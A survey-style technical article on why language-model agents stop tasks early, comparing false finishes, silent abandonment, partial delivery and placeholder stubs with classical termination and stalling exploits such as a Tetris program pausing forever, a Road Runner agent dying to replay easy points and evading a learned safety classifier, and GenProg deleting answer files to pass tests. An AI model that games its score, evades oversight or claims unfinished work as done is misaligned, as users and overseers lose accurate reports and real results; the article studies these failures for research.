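# Premature task termination by language-model agents and classical termination exploits

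## The behaviours being compared and how to tell whether they match

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing a series of actions, such as opening a file, running a command or querying a database. Such agents often stop before the work is done. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *SkillHorizon*, a benchmark of long business tasks. An agent had to publish 81 pages of documentation but submitted its final answer after completing 11, with 90% of its permitted tool calls unused. It submitted again when asked to confirm.

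Older programs did things that look related. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that played Nintendo games by trying to increase numbers in the console's memory. At Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and never unpaused.

Language-model agents and game-playing programs may end tasks early for the same reason, which is that getting out of the task raised their score more than doing it. Anyone can check this for a game-playing program by reading its code. Checking it for a commercial language model is much harder, because developers usually keep the training rewards private. It is therefore unclear whether the same incentives produce both behaviours or whether the behaviours only look alike.

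### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions that lead to high reward become more frequent.

An episode is one run of a task from start to end, and the agent can earn no more reward once it is over. A terminal state is a state that ends the episode, such as checkmate, death in many games, or a submitted answer.

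The agent's target is the return, which adds up the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode. Most formulations also discount, so that later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, matters a lot for long tasks. A reward of 100 that arrives after fifty steps counts for about 61 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, and for about 0.5 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent's continuation value is the return it can expect from now on if it does not stop.

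Designers sometimes add a living reward, which the agent receives at every step that it remains in the episode. This reward can be negative, such as a penalty of 1 per step to push a robot to reach its goal quickly, or positive, for tasks like keeping a pole balanced, where the aim is to last longer.

What is the end of an episode itself worth? *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), a study of algorithms that learn a reward from demonstrations, describes a way to write the answer out. After the last step the agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves. If the last step itself earns $r_T$, and the absorbing state pays a fixed reward $c$ at every step from then on, the return for the last step comes to

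$$R_T = r_T + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = r_T + \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$$

The standard version of the algorithm stops at $r_T$, which amounts to setting $c$ to zero. Whether zero is neutral depends on what the agent would have collected by continuing. It is an improvement if every remaining step has a negative reward and a loss if every remaining step has a positive one.

### Language models and the agents built on them

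A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well or records of an agent finishing a job. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader (a set of tests, a program or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Many set-ups use an outcome reward, given once, at the end of the run, for the final result. Some add a length penalty, which lowers the score of longer outputs.

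Each of these stages can teach a model something about when to stop. Pretraining text contains many documents that break off and code files with a "to do" comment where a function should be. Fine-tuning examples end wherever their makers chose to end them. Both stages train the model to match the text, whether or not the text completes a task. Only reinforcement learning scores the model on the results of stopping. An agent that quits early may therefore have learned to do so from a reward, or earlier, from pretraining or fine-tuning.

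Developers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in a harness. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as the combination of the model, which makes the choices, and the harness, which supplies the tools, file system, code execution and control flow. The harness sends the model the task and the history so far, the model replies with a tool call, the harness runs the call and appends the result, and the cycle repeats. The history has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once, so the harness may compress it when it grows too long. The harness used in the paper replaces history with a summary once the input reaches an estimated 200,000 tokens.

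A run ends when the model produces a stop action: an end-of-turn token, a final answer, or a call to a submit tool. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where models control robots by writing code, the stop action is a function named `done`, which ends the episode and records the agent's report and its claim of success or failure. In reinforcement learning terms, a stop action takes the agent to a terminal state.

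The harness also affects when a run ends. It can ask for confirmation, send the model back to work, or cut the run off. If it treats any message without a tool call as the end of the run, it will log a stop even when the model was only giving a progress report. It is therefore risky to attribute a stop to the model alone.

Murphy's Tetris program used its objective while it played, simulating many possible continuations and committing to the one that scored best. A deployed language-model agent normally has no such score available when it acts. If a reward explains why it stops, that reward shaped its behaviour during training.

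### Four ways of leaving work undone

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines premature termination as stopping execution before the task is fully completed. To compare incentives, we must also require that the agent itself decided to stop and that it still had budget left. Unfinished work of this kind takes four main forms, though a single run can show several.

- False finish: the agent presents an unfinished task as complete. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, while the database holds no record of either.
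- Open abandonment: the agent gives up and says so. "I'm unable to apply that override" is one of Advani's examples.
- Partial delivery: the agent hands in some of the required items and leaves out the rest, as with the 11 pages out of 81.
- A stub in place of the hard part: a placeholder fills the slot where the difficult work should be. Fei and colleagues found a research report whose required self-review read "To be filled in Stage F." The software equivalent is a function that returns a fixed value instead of computing one.

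Some cases are hard to classify. In another run from Fei and colleagues, the task called for a measure of prediction error. The agent modelled something else, then listed five limitations of its work without mentioning the substitution. This is abandonment, but the agent did not disclose it, and a reader who trusts the report will think the task was done. Another case is a borderline stub. The task required a search for the best setting of a quantum error-correction scheme, and the agent wrote a program that returns a stored answer by default. The program also contained real search code, but only ran it if an option was turned on, and the evaluation never turned it on.

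Stubs pose a separate problem for the comparison with games. An agent can write a placeholder for one part of the job near the start and then keep working for hours, so it cuts that part short without ending the task early. An explanation of why agents end episodes early therefore doesn't automatically apply to stubs.

Advani also examined agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, where the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success". Advani left them out of the analysis because a field that never varies carries no information about the agent's assessment of its work. Even where the claim does vary, "false finish" means only that the claim doesn't match the facts, not that the agent intended to deceive.

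Some unfinished runs do not belong in any of the four groups. An agent that runs out of budget has not decided to stop. Fei and colleagues describe one that obtained a usable result, judged its own metric too crude, and kept rebuilding its simulation until the system killed the run after about 1,600 seconds with nothing delivered. This is nearly the opposite of quitting early, but both would get a final score of zero. Crashes are a separate case, such as a run in the same study that ended because the model's provider rejected an image. *CodeActionBench* points out that if the system forces a run to end, nobody learns whether the agent thought it had succeeded.

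Stopping early can also be justified, since some tasks are impossible and an agent that reports this has done the right thing. *CodeActionBench* instructs its agents to call `done` when the task is complete or when they cannot proceed, so an agent that stops and honestly reports failure may be following its instructions. Cases where the agent is wrong about being stuck are harder to judge. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) draws a workable line by excluding failures that come from a genuine lack of information but counting those where an agent wrongly takes a tool to be unavailable and drops the subtask. On this view, whether a stop is justified depends on the actual state of the tools and the information, not on the agent's reasoning about them.

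This comparison requires two separate records, one of what happened in the world and one of what the agent did to end or continue the run. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in simulated physical environments, keeps these records separate. An agent can reach the goal without noticing and carry on, or report success when nothing has changed.

### Ending an episode and preventing its end

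The two best-known kinds of classical case are the program that dies on purpose and the program that pauses forever. They differ in whether the episode ends, though people tend to group them together as ways of escaping the game. Dying on purpose ends the episode where death is a terminal state, and it is then a termination exploit if it scores better than playing as intended. Pausing forever is a stalling exploit because it prevents the episode from ending.

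Ending an episode early and pausing to prolong it also have opposite incentives. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) distinguishes termination bias from survival bias. An agent that receives a negative reward at each step is prone to termination bias, which means it ends the episode as soon as it can to stop the losses. Positive rewards at each step lead to survival bias, where the agent prolongs the episode to collect more reward. An explanation of why one program terminates itself will therefore not explain why another pauses, unless the reward changes sign along the way.

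Whether a death ends the game depends on the set-up. In Bubble Bobble, Murphy's program began by wasting its spare lives. He thought this happened because losing a life registered as a quick move to the corner of the screen, where the character reappears. These deaths were not termination exploits, because the game continued. On its last life, the program played carefully and paused whenever the situation looked bad.

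A language-model agent that submits unfinished work has ended its episode, so it is structurally more like the program that dies than the Tetris program that pauses, although the Tetris story is probably more famous. Agents do show behaviour that looks like stalling. Bi and colleagues list "termination miss", in which an agent keeps taking steps after the task is complete, and "step loop", in which it repeats earlier steps without reason. Whether anything rewards an agent for these behaviours is a separate question.

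### Three tests

To say that the incentives match, and not just the behaviour, one needs answers to three questions.

1. Does the score favour stopping (or stalling)?
2. Did optimisation against that score produce the behaviour?
3. Does changing the score change it?

For the first, one compares what the agent gets by stopping now with its continuation value. Both should be measured by the rewards used in the agent's training, which a benchmark's score usually doesn't match. Liu and colleagues count a task as a success only if the final state meets every requirement, so the agent that stopped at 11 pages gained nothing by that measure. But we can infer little from this about its training, where a grader may have accepted unfinished work or a length penalty may have lowered the reward for long attempts.

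A score can favour stopping without being the reason an agent stops. Suppose that a length penalty rewards short runs, but the model already gave up just as early before reinforcement learning began. The penalty then doesn't explain where the behaviour came from. To find out whether a score caused the behaviour, one has to examine the optimisation itself, for example by comparing the model before and after training on the score. Optimisation here includes reinforcement learning, evolution, and the kind of search that Murphy's program ran while it played.

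A small example shows why changing the score is useful. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. In one version every step earns +1, so the best policy is to stay, while in the other every step earns −1, so the best policy is to leave at once. A faulty algorithm that ends every episode at the first opportunity would act optimally in the −1 version, so observing it there could not distinguish it from an algorithm that responds to the reward. In the +1 version, the faulty algorithm would still leave, while the sound one would stay.

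With a language model, the equivalent experiment is to change the training reward and train again, which takes a lot of compute. Changing the prompt takes less, but it tests the agent's response to instructions rather than the effect of the reward. If an agent works longer because its prompt tells it to keep going, the reward that shaped it is still the same.

Similar behaviour does not answer any of the three questions. Catalogues of agent failures mostly sort runs by what the trace shows. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for instance, lists "Stopping Too Early" as one of 36 kinds of exception. That is a sensible way to organise debugging, but the label fits any early stop, whatever caused it. To build a test set for their diagnostic tool, Bi and colleagues took successful runs and injected failures into them, including premature termination. Some of the resulting traces therefore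 show agents stopping too soon because the experimenters intervened.

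## Theory: when ending or stalling an episode maximises reward

Anyone who knows a task's rewards can tell whether stopping earns a higher score by comparing the value of stopping with the value of continuing.

### The stopping rule

Suppose that an agent in state $s$ can stop. Let $T(s)$ be the value of stopping there, meaning any reward for the final result plus whatever the terminal state pays afterwards, which is usually nothing. If the agent takes some other action $a$, it receives the reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Its continuation value is the best it can do this way:

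$$C(s) = \max_{a \neq \text{stop}} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

where $V(s')$ is the highest expected return available from $s'$. Since the agent must either stop or continue,

$$V(s) = \max\{T(s),\, C(s)\}$$

This is a form of the Bellman equation, the standard equation for optimal decisions over time. The agent should stop when $T(s) > C(s)$. A policy that continues in a state where $T$ exceeds $C$ earns a return of at most $C$ from that state, so switching to the stop action would gain at least $T - C$. The same argument in reverse rules out stopping where $C$ exceeds $T$.

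The rule includes neither the rewards the agent has already collected nor whether the task is complete. Completion matters only if stopping in a finished state yields more reward than stopping in an unfinished one.

A reward for the final result does not by itself favour stopping early. Suppose that there is no penalty per step, later rewards are not discounted, and the agent can always wait a step without changing anything. It can then stop one step later for the same payoff, so the value of continuing, $C(s)$, is at least the value of stopping, $T(s)$. Stopping early can be strictly better only if there is a penalty per step, such as a length penalty, if later rewards are discounted, or if the agent cannot continue without risking what it already has.

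A small example shows how a step cost can make a bad ending the best choice. A bad exit worth −1 is one step away, a good exit worth +1 is five steps away, and every step pays a living reward $r$, with no discounting. Leaving by the bad exit earns $r - 1$ in total and leaving by the good one earns $5r + 1$. The bad exit wins when

$$r - 1 > 5r + 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad r < -0.5$$

At $r = -0.6$, for instance, the total is −1.6 for the bad exit and −2 for the good one. The good exit's own reward is 2 higher, but the four extra steps needed to reach it subtract 2.4.

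With a slightly positive living reward of $r = +0.02$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, staying in the episode forever is worth $0.02/(1-0.99) = 2$. Walking to the good exit is worth only about 1.05, of which the exit itself contributes 0.95. In general, an agent that can stay indefinitely should do so when $r/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds the value of the best exit, which here means any $r$ above 0.01. The best choice also depends on the discount factor. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, staying forever would be worth only 0.2, and the agent should walk to the good exit.

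### The 4×3 grid world

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, works through an example in which moves can go wrong. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square walled off. The top-right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. All squares except the exits give the same living reward, and rewards are not discounted. The best policy depends on the size of the living reward.

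| Living reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round where the short cut passes the −1 exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Go to +1 and take no risk at all of slipping into −1 |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

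Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) show the policies square by square. In the harshest range, an agent at the start heads for the −1 exit, four moves away, rather than the +1 exit, five moves away. A rough calculation shows why the threshold is where it is. A move succeeds with probability 0.8, so advancing one square takes about 1.25 tries. At −1.6284 per try, one extra square lowers the total reward by about 2.04, slightly more than the difference of 2 between the exits.

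When the penalty per step is close to zero, the agent acts very cautiously. In the square beside the −1 exit, it pushes into the wall on the opposite side. It can then only stay put or slip up or down, so it cannot fall into the exit, and it leaves the square after five tries on average. When the reward per step is positive, the agent collects an infinite total by never exiting.

Hahsler's *MDP* programs the same grid with rewards attached to moves instead of squares. A move into an exit gives a reward of only +1 or −1, so every run that ends has one fewer penalty of 0.04. The value of the start square is 0.745, compared with 0.705 in the textbook, but the best policy is the same. Adding the same amount to every run cannot change which policy is best, although adding the same amount to every step can.

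### Adding a constant to every reward

Take a task that never ends and add a constant $c$ to the reward at every step. The return of any policy, from any state, becomes

$$G' = G + c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = G + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

The extra term does not depend on the policy, so when episodes never end, adding the constant does not change the ranking of policies. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) uses the Bellman equation to prove the same result, as a lemma that such shifts leave the optimal policy unchanged. Its equation has no separate terminal value, so the lemma applies only if the constant is added in every state, including any absorbing state.

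If the episode ends after $n$ steps and nothing follows, the sum stops early:

$$G' = G + c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

Without discounting, the extra term is $cn$, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes. If the agent's choices affect $n$, the best policy can change. The two-exit example proves this. At $r = 0$ the good exit returns 1 and the bad exit returns −1, but subtracting 0.6 from the reward at every step makes the bad exit best.

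According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), the shift is safe if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. This holds for tasks that never end and for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

The same paper points out that human preferences may not fully determine the reward an algorithm infers from them. A common model assumes that people compare two segments of behaviour by the sum of rewards in each. If the segments are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both sums equally, so the preferences cannot determine the constant. Yet the constant may decide whether the agent should finish the task, quit or stall. The paper suggests that this may partly explain why researchers so often force every episode to a fixed length.

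Extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning can cause similar trouble. Potential-based shaping gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and pays $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$. Over $n$ steps the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

$$\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

An agent therefore gains nothing by cycling through the same states. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and the optimal policies stay the same. In an episode that ends, the first term depends on the final state, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that this can change the optimal policy. Suppose that $\Phi$ measures the share of the work done. An agent that quits halfway then keeps half the bonus, even if the original task gave no reward for half the work. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in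 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard remedy of setting $\Phi$ to zero at every terminal state. Shaping then contributes $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every episode, wherever it ends.

### Death in universal agents

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a version of the shift result for a very general class of agents. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that can learn any computable environment. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to prove results about agents in general. A related model, AIμ, knows its environment from the start.

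AIXI predicts its next observation with probabilities that may add up to less than 1. For example, it might give the only two possible observations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, which leaves 0.1 missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no further observations and takes no further actions. They prove that every policy has the same value as it would if death led to an absorbing state with a reward of zero, even though nobody has to program that reward into the agent.

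The behaviour of AIμ follows from the stopping rule with $T = 0$. If all rewards are zero or positive, and some available action has a value above zero, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, continuing is worth less than zero, so AIμ chooses certain death whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best because the shift leaves the reward for death at zero. If the designer gave the agent an explicit death state and shifted that state's reward along with the others, the preference would not flip.

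AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying is biased because it can observe that it has survived but never that it has died. Martin and colleagues show that each risk it survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe, and that its estimated probability of death along the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still expect to die if it acted differently, since an agent that never steps off a cliff gets no evidence that doing so is safe.

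Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism, so that an agent destroys itself once it is capable of doing so. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and warn that agents that can be run in practice may behave differently from the agents they model. The proofs therefore show what an agent that perfectly maximises a given reward would do.

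### Reward bias in imitation learning

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that an implicit zero at the end of an episode can mislead an algorithm used in practice. They studied adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's. Its output $D$ estimates the probability that a step came from the expert. The agent earns a reward for steps that pass as the expert's.

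One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative and so produces survival bias. Another, $\log D$, is never positive and so produces termination bias. A third, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can take either sign. Early in training, however, the agent imitates the expert poorly and the discriminator easily distinguishes the two. Most rewards are therefore negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

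Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the positive case with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of each policy's steps, so the discriminator gives it 0.5. The move to the goal is half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the looping policy's, so it gets 2/3. The expert never moves from 2 back to 1, so that move gets 0. With logarithms to base 10, as in their figures, the rewards for the three moves are about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route returns about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06. A perfectly trained discriminator therefore gives the agent more reward for looping than for copying the expert.

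In one experiment, they froze an untrained discriminator at 0.5 for every step and used its reward to train a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper. The robot had no expert examples and received the same positive reward at each step, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent that had directly copied demonstrations. Much of what looked like successful imitation could thus come from the sign of the reward, because a positive reward at every step encourages the robot to stay upright, which raises its score in Hopper.

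The positive reward hurt performance in tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. With this reward and no special treatment of the terminal state, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour from 600 demonstrations.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by learning a reward for the ending itself. When an episode finishes, the algorithm moves the agent to an absorbing state, marked by an extra input set to one while all the others are zero. The discriminator is trained on this state in both the expert's runs and the agent's, and learns a reward for it. Reaching the state can earn a reward if the expert ends episodes promptly, or a penalty if the expert keeps going. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. They also tried adding the absorbing state's total reward by formula, but training was much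 less stable.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* notes that the absorbing-state repair turns a task of finite length into an infinite one and requires extra software around the environment. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* raises a more serious problem with tasks that may have several terminal states, only some of which count as success. The absorbing state looks the same after every ending, so only the rewards for earlier steps can distinguish success from failure.

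### Time limits

Most training programs also cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the right way to handle this limit depends on whether it is part of the task or used only for training.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains, because the best action can depend on it. In one example, the agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and each step spent in the trap gives a reward of −1. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, but for an agent that doesn't know the time remaining, the best policy is never to jump. An agent controlling the simulated robot Hopper learned something similar when it was given the time remaining. It jumped forward just before the limit to gain distance, although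 it would have fallen had the episode continued.

Giving up can also be rational for an agent that knows how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues built a grid with one goal worth a reward of 50 and another worth 20. Each move carries a penalty of 1, standing still carries none, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that knows the time remaining goes to the nearest goal if it can get there in time. Otherwise it stays put, because moving would only reduce its total reward.

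If the limit exists only for training, the program must not treat it as a real ending. Many algorithms learn a state's value by bootstrapping, which means that they use their own estimate of the next state's value, $\hat v(s')$, in place of rewards they have not yet seen. The learning target should be

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including time-outs} \end{cases}$$

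A program that uses the first line at a time-out counts future rewards as zero, even though they were only unobserved. With the correct target, the agent on the grid learned to head for the goal worth 50. Hopper, trained in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Pardo and colleagues also observed stalling in Hopper, where the task is to move forward but the agent receives a bonus for staying alive. Without discounting, an agent that could not observe the time remaining learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

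### Optimal policies and trained agents

These results all concern the policy that earns the most reward, but a trained agent may have learned a different one. On the grid with two goals, the standard agent walked towards the nearest goal even when it had too little time to reach it. Standing still would have scored higher, but the agent did not learn to give up because its learning algorithm treated states that differed only in the time remaining as the same.

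It is also unsafe to infer the incentive from the behaviour. In the two-exit example, an agent that takes the bad exit could be responding to any living reward below −0.5, or it could have copied demonstrations that ended there, with no reward involved. Theory can show which rewards make quitting or stalling the best policy, but not whether a particular system learned it for that reason. Kostrikov and colleagues could tell how much of Hopper's success came from the sign of its reward because they retrained it without the demonstrations.

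The stopping rule applies to a language-model agent just as it does to a robot on a grid. Using it requires knowing the grader's reward for unfinished work, any penalty for length, the discount factor, and how runs that hit a limit are treated, none of which appears in a transcript of the agent quitting.

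## Case reports from game-playing programs, learning agents and evolved software

In most of the classical cases, the score the program was maximising is known, so we can work out whether dying or stalling led to a higher score. The answer often differs from the popular account. Several programs that died deliberately did so to keep scoring, and very few ended an episode to avoid the rest of it.

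### The Tetris program

Murphy's program works out an objective from a short recording of a person playing. It has no built-in rules about what it means to win at Tetris or any other game. The Nintendo console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, where games store values such as the score, the level and the player's position. Murphy assumed that winning always means some of these values go up.

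A single number is often not enough. When Mario finishes World 1-4 he moves on to World 2-1, so the level number drops from 4 to 1 although he has made progress. The program therefore looks for ordered lists of memory locations, and compares two moments of a game as one would order two words in a dictionary, by the first place where they differ. With the list (world, level), 2-1 comes after 1-4. A list qualifies if its value never falls during the part of the recording used to build it. The program builds 50 lists from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and more from frames spaced evenly through it. Each list then gets a weight:

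$$w = v(M_{\text{last}}) - v(M_{\text{first}})$$

Here $M$ is the memory contents at a given frame, and $v(M)$ is the share of the values seen in the recording that are below the current one. A list that starts low and ends high gets a weight near 1, and the program ignores any list whose weight is negative. The weighted lists make up the objective.

The program runs the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save its state and return to it. It maintains 40 "futures", which are sequences of button presses lasting between 50 and 800 frames, or roughly 1 to 13 seconds. It builds them mostly from ten-frame snippets of the human player's button presses. At each step it takes the first ten frames of each future as a candidate move, tries every candidate followed by every future, and commits to the candidate with the best prospects of raising the objective. It therefore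 simulates about 1,600 continuations for each sixth of a second of play.

The program found the pause by search, simulating what would happen with and without it. It does try snippets more often if they seem to have helped, but it doesn't train a policy on the rewards of past games, so this isn't reinforcement learning. It had not learned from earlier defeats that pausing was a good idea.

Murphy thinks that the program stacked the pieces badly because placing a piece earns a few points, which would have counted as progress. It had a reason to drop pieces quickly but little reason to fit them together, and it never completed a line. As the screen filled up, its play improved slightly, probably because some of the futures it considered now reached the end of the game, and then it paused the game.

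Murphy doesn't explain why pausing scored better in Tetris, but the design suggests a reason. Losing presumably resets numbers such as the score, so lists that contain them fall, while pausing leaves them unchanged. Pausing may even raise the objective slightly. Murphy suggests that a paused game of Bubble Bobble looks like modest progress because some memory locations, such as the one that tracks the music, keep advancing. Any continuation that unpaused the Tetris game would have lost within seconds, so the comparison would favour staying paused at every later step too.

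The program could pause only because Murphy had pressed Start to get through the menus while recording his game, which put that button among the snippets. He disliked the effect but didn't want to ban the button. At the beginning of the Tetris run, the program spent several seconds going in and out of the menu.

Murphy happened to change the objective in Super Mario Bros. when he fixed a bug in the weights. The bug had given credit to lists that started high and then declined. Before the fix, Mario would jump onto a ledge in World 1-2 to collect four coins, then stay in the dead end beside it until time ran out. After the fix, in each of about three attempts, Mario took the coins, jumped back down almost immediately and went on to finish the level. The stalling stopped when the objective changed, but a few runs of a different game are weak evidence about Tetris, which Murphy did not rerun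 with a different objective.

### The Road Runner agent

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from the Coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning, with its points as the reward. Such agents often learn to die on purpose in Level 1.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list maintained by the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna, describes an agent that kills itself at the end of Level 1 to avoid losing in Level 2. The paper on this agent gives a different reason. If the agent dies at a precise moment, it has to repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more points than it would on Level 2.

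The death therefore does not end the episode, so this is not a termination exploit. It is closer to stalling, because the agent stays where points are easy to get. But each death presumably uses up a life, so the agent can't keep the game going indefinitely this way.

Dying increased the agent's reward only because the agent was bad at Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum, one that a human player would never get stuck in. The stopping rule compares stopping with the best possible way of continuing, but a learning agent has to rely on the reward it currently gets when it continues. Training can therefore teach a weak agent to avoid the later levels even when finishing the game would score higher. The same could happen to a language-model agent in training if it almost never managed the hard part of a task and the grader gave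 some credit for the rest.

Saunders and colleagues wanted to train agents without a single catastrophe, and in this game they counted every death on Level 1 as one. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched the agent, replaced any move that was about to get it killed and penalised the agent for it. A classifier trained on that person's decisions then took over. Deaths stayed rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to get itself killed by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The classifier presumably missed the danger because the position looked unlike its training examples.

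The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's training data and retrained it. Deaths fell from about one in 500 frames to one in 10,000, compared with one in 200 for an agent with no oversight. The agent found a second way to get the same reward after the first was blocked, which is good evidence that the score was driving the behaviour. Earlier spikes in the death rate had coincided with drops in reward, so Saunders and colleagues did not attribute them to the exploit.

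A comparison agent received a penalty for each death instead of having its moves blocked. This is a more direct test of the score's role in the exploit, because blocking moves changes what an agent can do as well as what it earns. The penalty was 15,000 points larger than the best score any agent had achieved, so points earned after a death could never make up for it. This agent died far less often than an agent with no oversight, as one would expect if the score caused the exploit.

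But the agent's deaths did not appear to be falling to zero. At random times it got stuck with a policy that killed it quickly and greatly reduced its reward. Saunders and colleagues attributed similar lapses in Pong, where they had forbidden the agent to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen, to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as training continues. The forbidden moves stopped completely only when the researchers froze the network and made it always take its top-rated action. An agent can evidently die early repeatedly even when dying greatly lowers its score, and someone who saw only the deaths could easily mistake them for an exploit.

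### Evolved software

An evolutionary algorithm copies programs with random changes, scores them with a fitness function, and lets the best ones produce more offspring. The fitness function serves the same purpose as reward in reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' stories of unexpected results from their algorithms.

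Three of the stories are about GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty software by evolving patches, scoring each one by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test code then gave it and its peers perfect scores. In a third project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because they did no computation.

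The sleeping programs are a stalling exploit, but Lehman and colleagues don't say how the programs scored on the ordinary tests, so it is hard to know how much the sleeping gained. In the empty-list case, by contrast, the repaired program runs and finishes normally. It is the classical case most like a stub, and it passed the tests. It is also closer to a coding agent's work than any of the games are, since in both cases an automatic process writes code that is scored by tests. However, GenProg selected its variants by their test scores, whereas a language model may have learned to write stubs in pretraining.

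Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score removed these behaviours and eventually produced properly repaired programs. But they say this in one sentence covering all three projects, give no numbers, and do not separate changes to the fitness function from outright bans on certain behaviours. Krakovna's list cites Weimer's 2013 talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, as the source for the empty-list and deleted-files cases. Weimer helped create GenProg and co-wrote the 2018 collection, so the account is first-hand, though brief.

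These stories don't show how often GenProg did this sort of thing. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), GenProg's creators credit it with showing that a program could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs, but the stories leave those patches out.

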